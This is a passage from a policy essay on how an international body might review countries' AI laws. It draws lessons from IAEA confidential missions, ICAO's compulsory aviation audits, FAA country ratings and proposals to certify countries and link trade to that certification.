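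The IAEA protects secrets by using separate services for different kinds of review. Its regulatory missions cover civil safety and exclude weapons. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service examines how countries guard nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, and its reports are confidential unless the host decides otherwise. The United States invited a team from this service in 2013 to examine, among other things, a research reactor in Maryland, and China invited one in 2017. Both governments let foreign experts study weaknesses that they would not have made public.

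An AI review could do the same, with a public report on the statute and the regulator's powers, staff and independence, and a confidential annex on testing and security. Participants at Tanner and colleagues' forum similarly suggested separating what developers should disclose publicly from what only institutions and evaluators should see. Voters couldn't check the annex. To limit that problem, the reviewers could publish how many findings it contained and, two years later, how many the government had fixed.

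Separating civil from military uses is harder for AI than for nuclear power. A power reactor is different from a warhead, but a government may use the same AI model for office work and military planning. A ministry could keep reviewers away from an awkward case by calling it a defence matter, often truthfully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that an agency could use cryptography to monitor requirements remotely. This might confirm how much computing power a developer had used without revealing its code, but it wouldn't show whether an official had been afraid to act on that figure.

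### How aviation made review compulsory

Civil aviation went from voluntary reviews to compulsory ones in about three years. In 1996 ICAO, the UN agency for aviation, began offering confidential assessments to governments that asked. A conference of national aviation chiefs called for compulsory audits in 1997, ICAO's members agreed in 1998, and the audits started in January 1999. In 2006 the members also agreed to let ICAO publish results.

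The audits are of governments rather than airlines, which makes them a close match for a review of AI laws. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the steps:

1. ICAO plans its visits each year, giving weight to the amount of air traffic, earlier results and slow progress on known problems.
2. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight elements, starting with the aviation law and ending with how the authorities resolve safety problems.
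3. If the government can't show that it complies on a question, the auditors issue a finding.
4. The share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer becomes the country's score.
5. The government corrects the problem and sends evidence. ICAO checks this from its headquarters or sends a second team, and then updates the score.

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 states, including the United States and China. The six it had never audited were Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, which have been affected by war, and Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu, which are very small. A voluntary scheme, unlike ICAO's mandatory audits, would tend to miss countries that are reluctant to be reviewed.

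Compulsion has not made every country good at oversight. The average score of the 159 states audited under the current method rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. Of 89 repeat audits, 50 ended with a higher score and 39 with a lower one. ICAO reads this as a sign that its programme works, which is generous given how many scores fell. Countries averaged 78 percent for writing laws but 57 percent for resolving safety problems, and the FATF found the same gap.

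Flying has become far safer. ICAO found that the number of fatal accidents since 1999 was well below what it would have been if the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued as traffic grew. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved over those years, and ICAO credits technology and other oversight measures along with its audits. The audits probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because nearly every country was in the programme and there is no good comparison group.

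The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning against relying too heavily on favourable reviews of leading countries. ICAO had given the United States one of the higher scores in the world for aviation oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nonetheless left much of the checking of the new aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. Importing countries still needed to be willing to act by themselves, and the same would be true of an AI regulator in Jakarta or Nairobi that had read a favourable review of American law.

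### Why governments put up with it

Access to the American market helped. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts a country in Category 2 if, for example, it lacks the laws needed to certify and oversee its airlines. Its airlines can then keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The FAA judges countries against ICAO's standards, but its ratings are separate from ICAO's audits.

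Mexico lost the FAA's top aviation safety rating in May 2021. Its congress amended the aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the rating that September. Losing the rating led Mexico to change a statute in just over two years, even though national pride made foreign inspections a sensitive issue there.

The country with the largest aviation industry wanted everyone else reviewed and accepted the same audits itself, but the country with the largest AI industry objects to review. The EU could use access to its market to press for review, as happened in aviation, but the pressure would be weaker. An airline that can't fly to New York loses a route, whereas a developer that stays out of Europe can still train and use its models at home.

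### Certifying countries and tying trade to the certificate

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed applying this idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. A company would answer only to its own country's regulator, and the organisation would judge whether that country's rules and enforcement met an international minimum.

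Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* describes a certification scheme that would use trade to press countries to join. A few countries could start by agreeing on minimum standards and certifying one another. To keep its certificate, each would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. Members might also have to stop selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips. A member that broke the bans would lose its certificate, so none could profit by trading with outsiders while the rest held back. Countries outside would lose markets and chips until they joined. The scheme leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

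The design addresses the selection problem, since a reluctant government faces penalties if it stays out. The organisation also doesn't need to enter a company's premises. But the design would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so a club without the United States couldn't cut off its supply. The club's members would also have to ban American AI from their own offices and hospitals. A bank can avoid business with a small country on the FATF's grey list much more easily than Canada could give up American software.

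Recent events suggest that the United States has more leverage than the countries that rely on its AI models. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments worried about losing access are unlikely to threaten a boycott.

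Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the ban, because they can't tell by looking at a car door whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. AI now has some part in making many goods. The ban would be workable for AI services sold directly, such as chatbots and coding tools, but almost impossible to enforce on everything else.

Trade law would probably allow an AI certificate that required countries to achieve certain results without making them copy the EU's AI Act, judging by a dispute over shrimp imports. In 1989 Congress barred shrimp from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles, and American officials began certifying countries. Asian exporters complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeal judges ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same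 rules as its own. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let countries use other methods that worked about as well.

A certificate worth billions in trade would also attract the kind of pressure that led World Bank staff to change China's score, and it would give governments more reason to keep the minimum low. The certificate would probably work only after several years of ordinary reviews had shown which requirements matter.

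### Starting with willing middle powers

The remaining option is to start without the United States and China, among the "middle powers" that Schwab and colleagues studied. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in that sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. These countries are good candidates for an early review because their draft laws can still change.

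Such a group could be useful on its own. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit, and reviewers could help find those gaps. Members could also learn whether they can rely on one another's tests. At the Geneva session, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House takes this to include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, all of which reviewers need to compare two laws.

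Schwab and colleagues describe two views on how far this would affect frontier developers. Some analysts argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply write more documents for strict markets, so demanding rules in one place change little elsewhere. Others reply that signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to build safety measures into the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market costs too much, so they will apply the code worldwide. The second view seems right for safeguards built in during training, and the first for paperwork. Reviewers in a middle-power group should therefore look hardest at requirements that would change the model.

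The group could do nothing about a system that an American or Chinese company trains and uses only internally, and its members might learn of a dangerous one from the news.

Larger countries have sometimes joined review bodies that started small. Seventeen European states founded GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption reviewer, in 1999, and the United States joined the next year. The decision was easy because the US government was already campaigning against corruption abroad. A US government that wanted other countries to regulate AI might likewise agree to have its own AI laws reviewed.

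A group of middle powers wouldn't have to wait for the countries with the leading AI developers to agree to review. Since 2007, the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum on emissions trading, has let American states and Canadian provinces join alongside national governments. If an AI review group had similar membership rules, California could submit its own law, giving reviewers at least one statute that binds frontier developers where they work.
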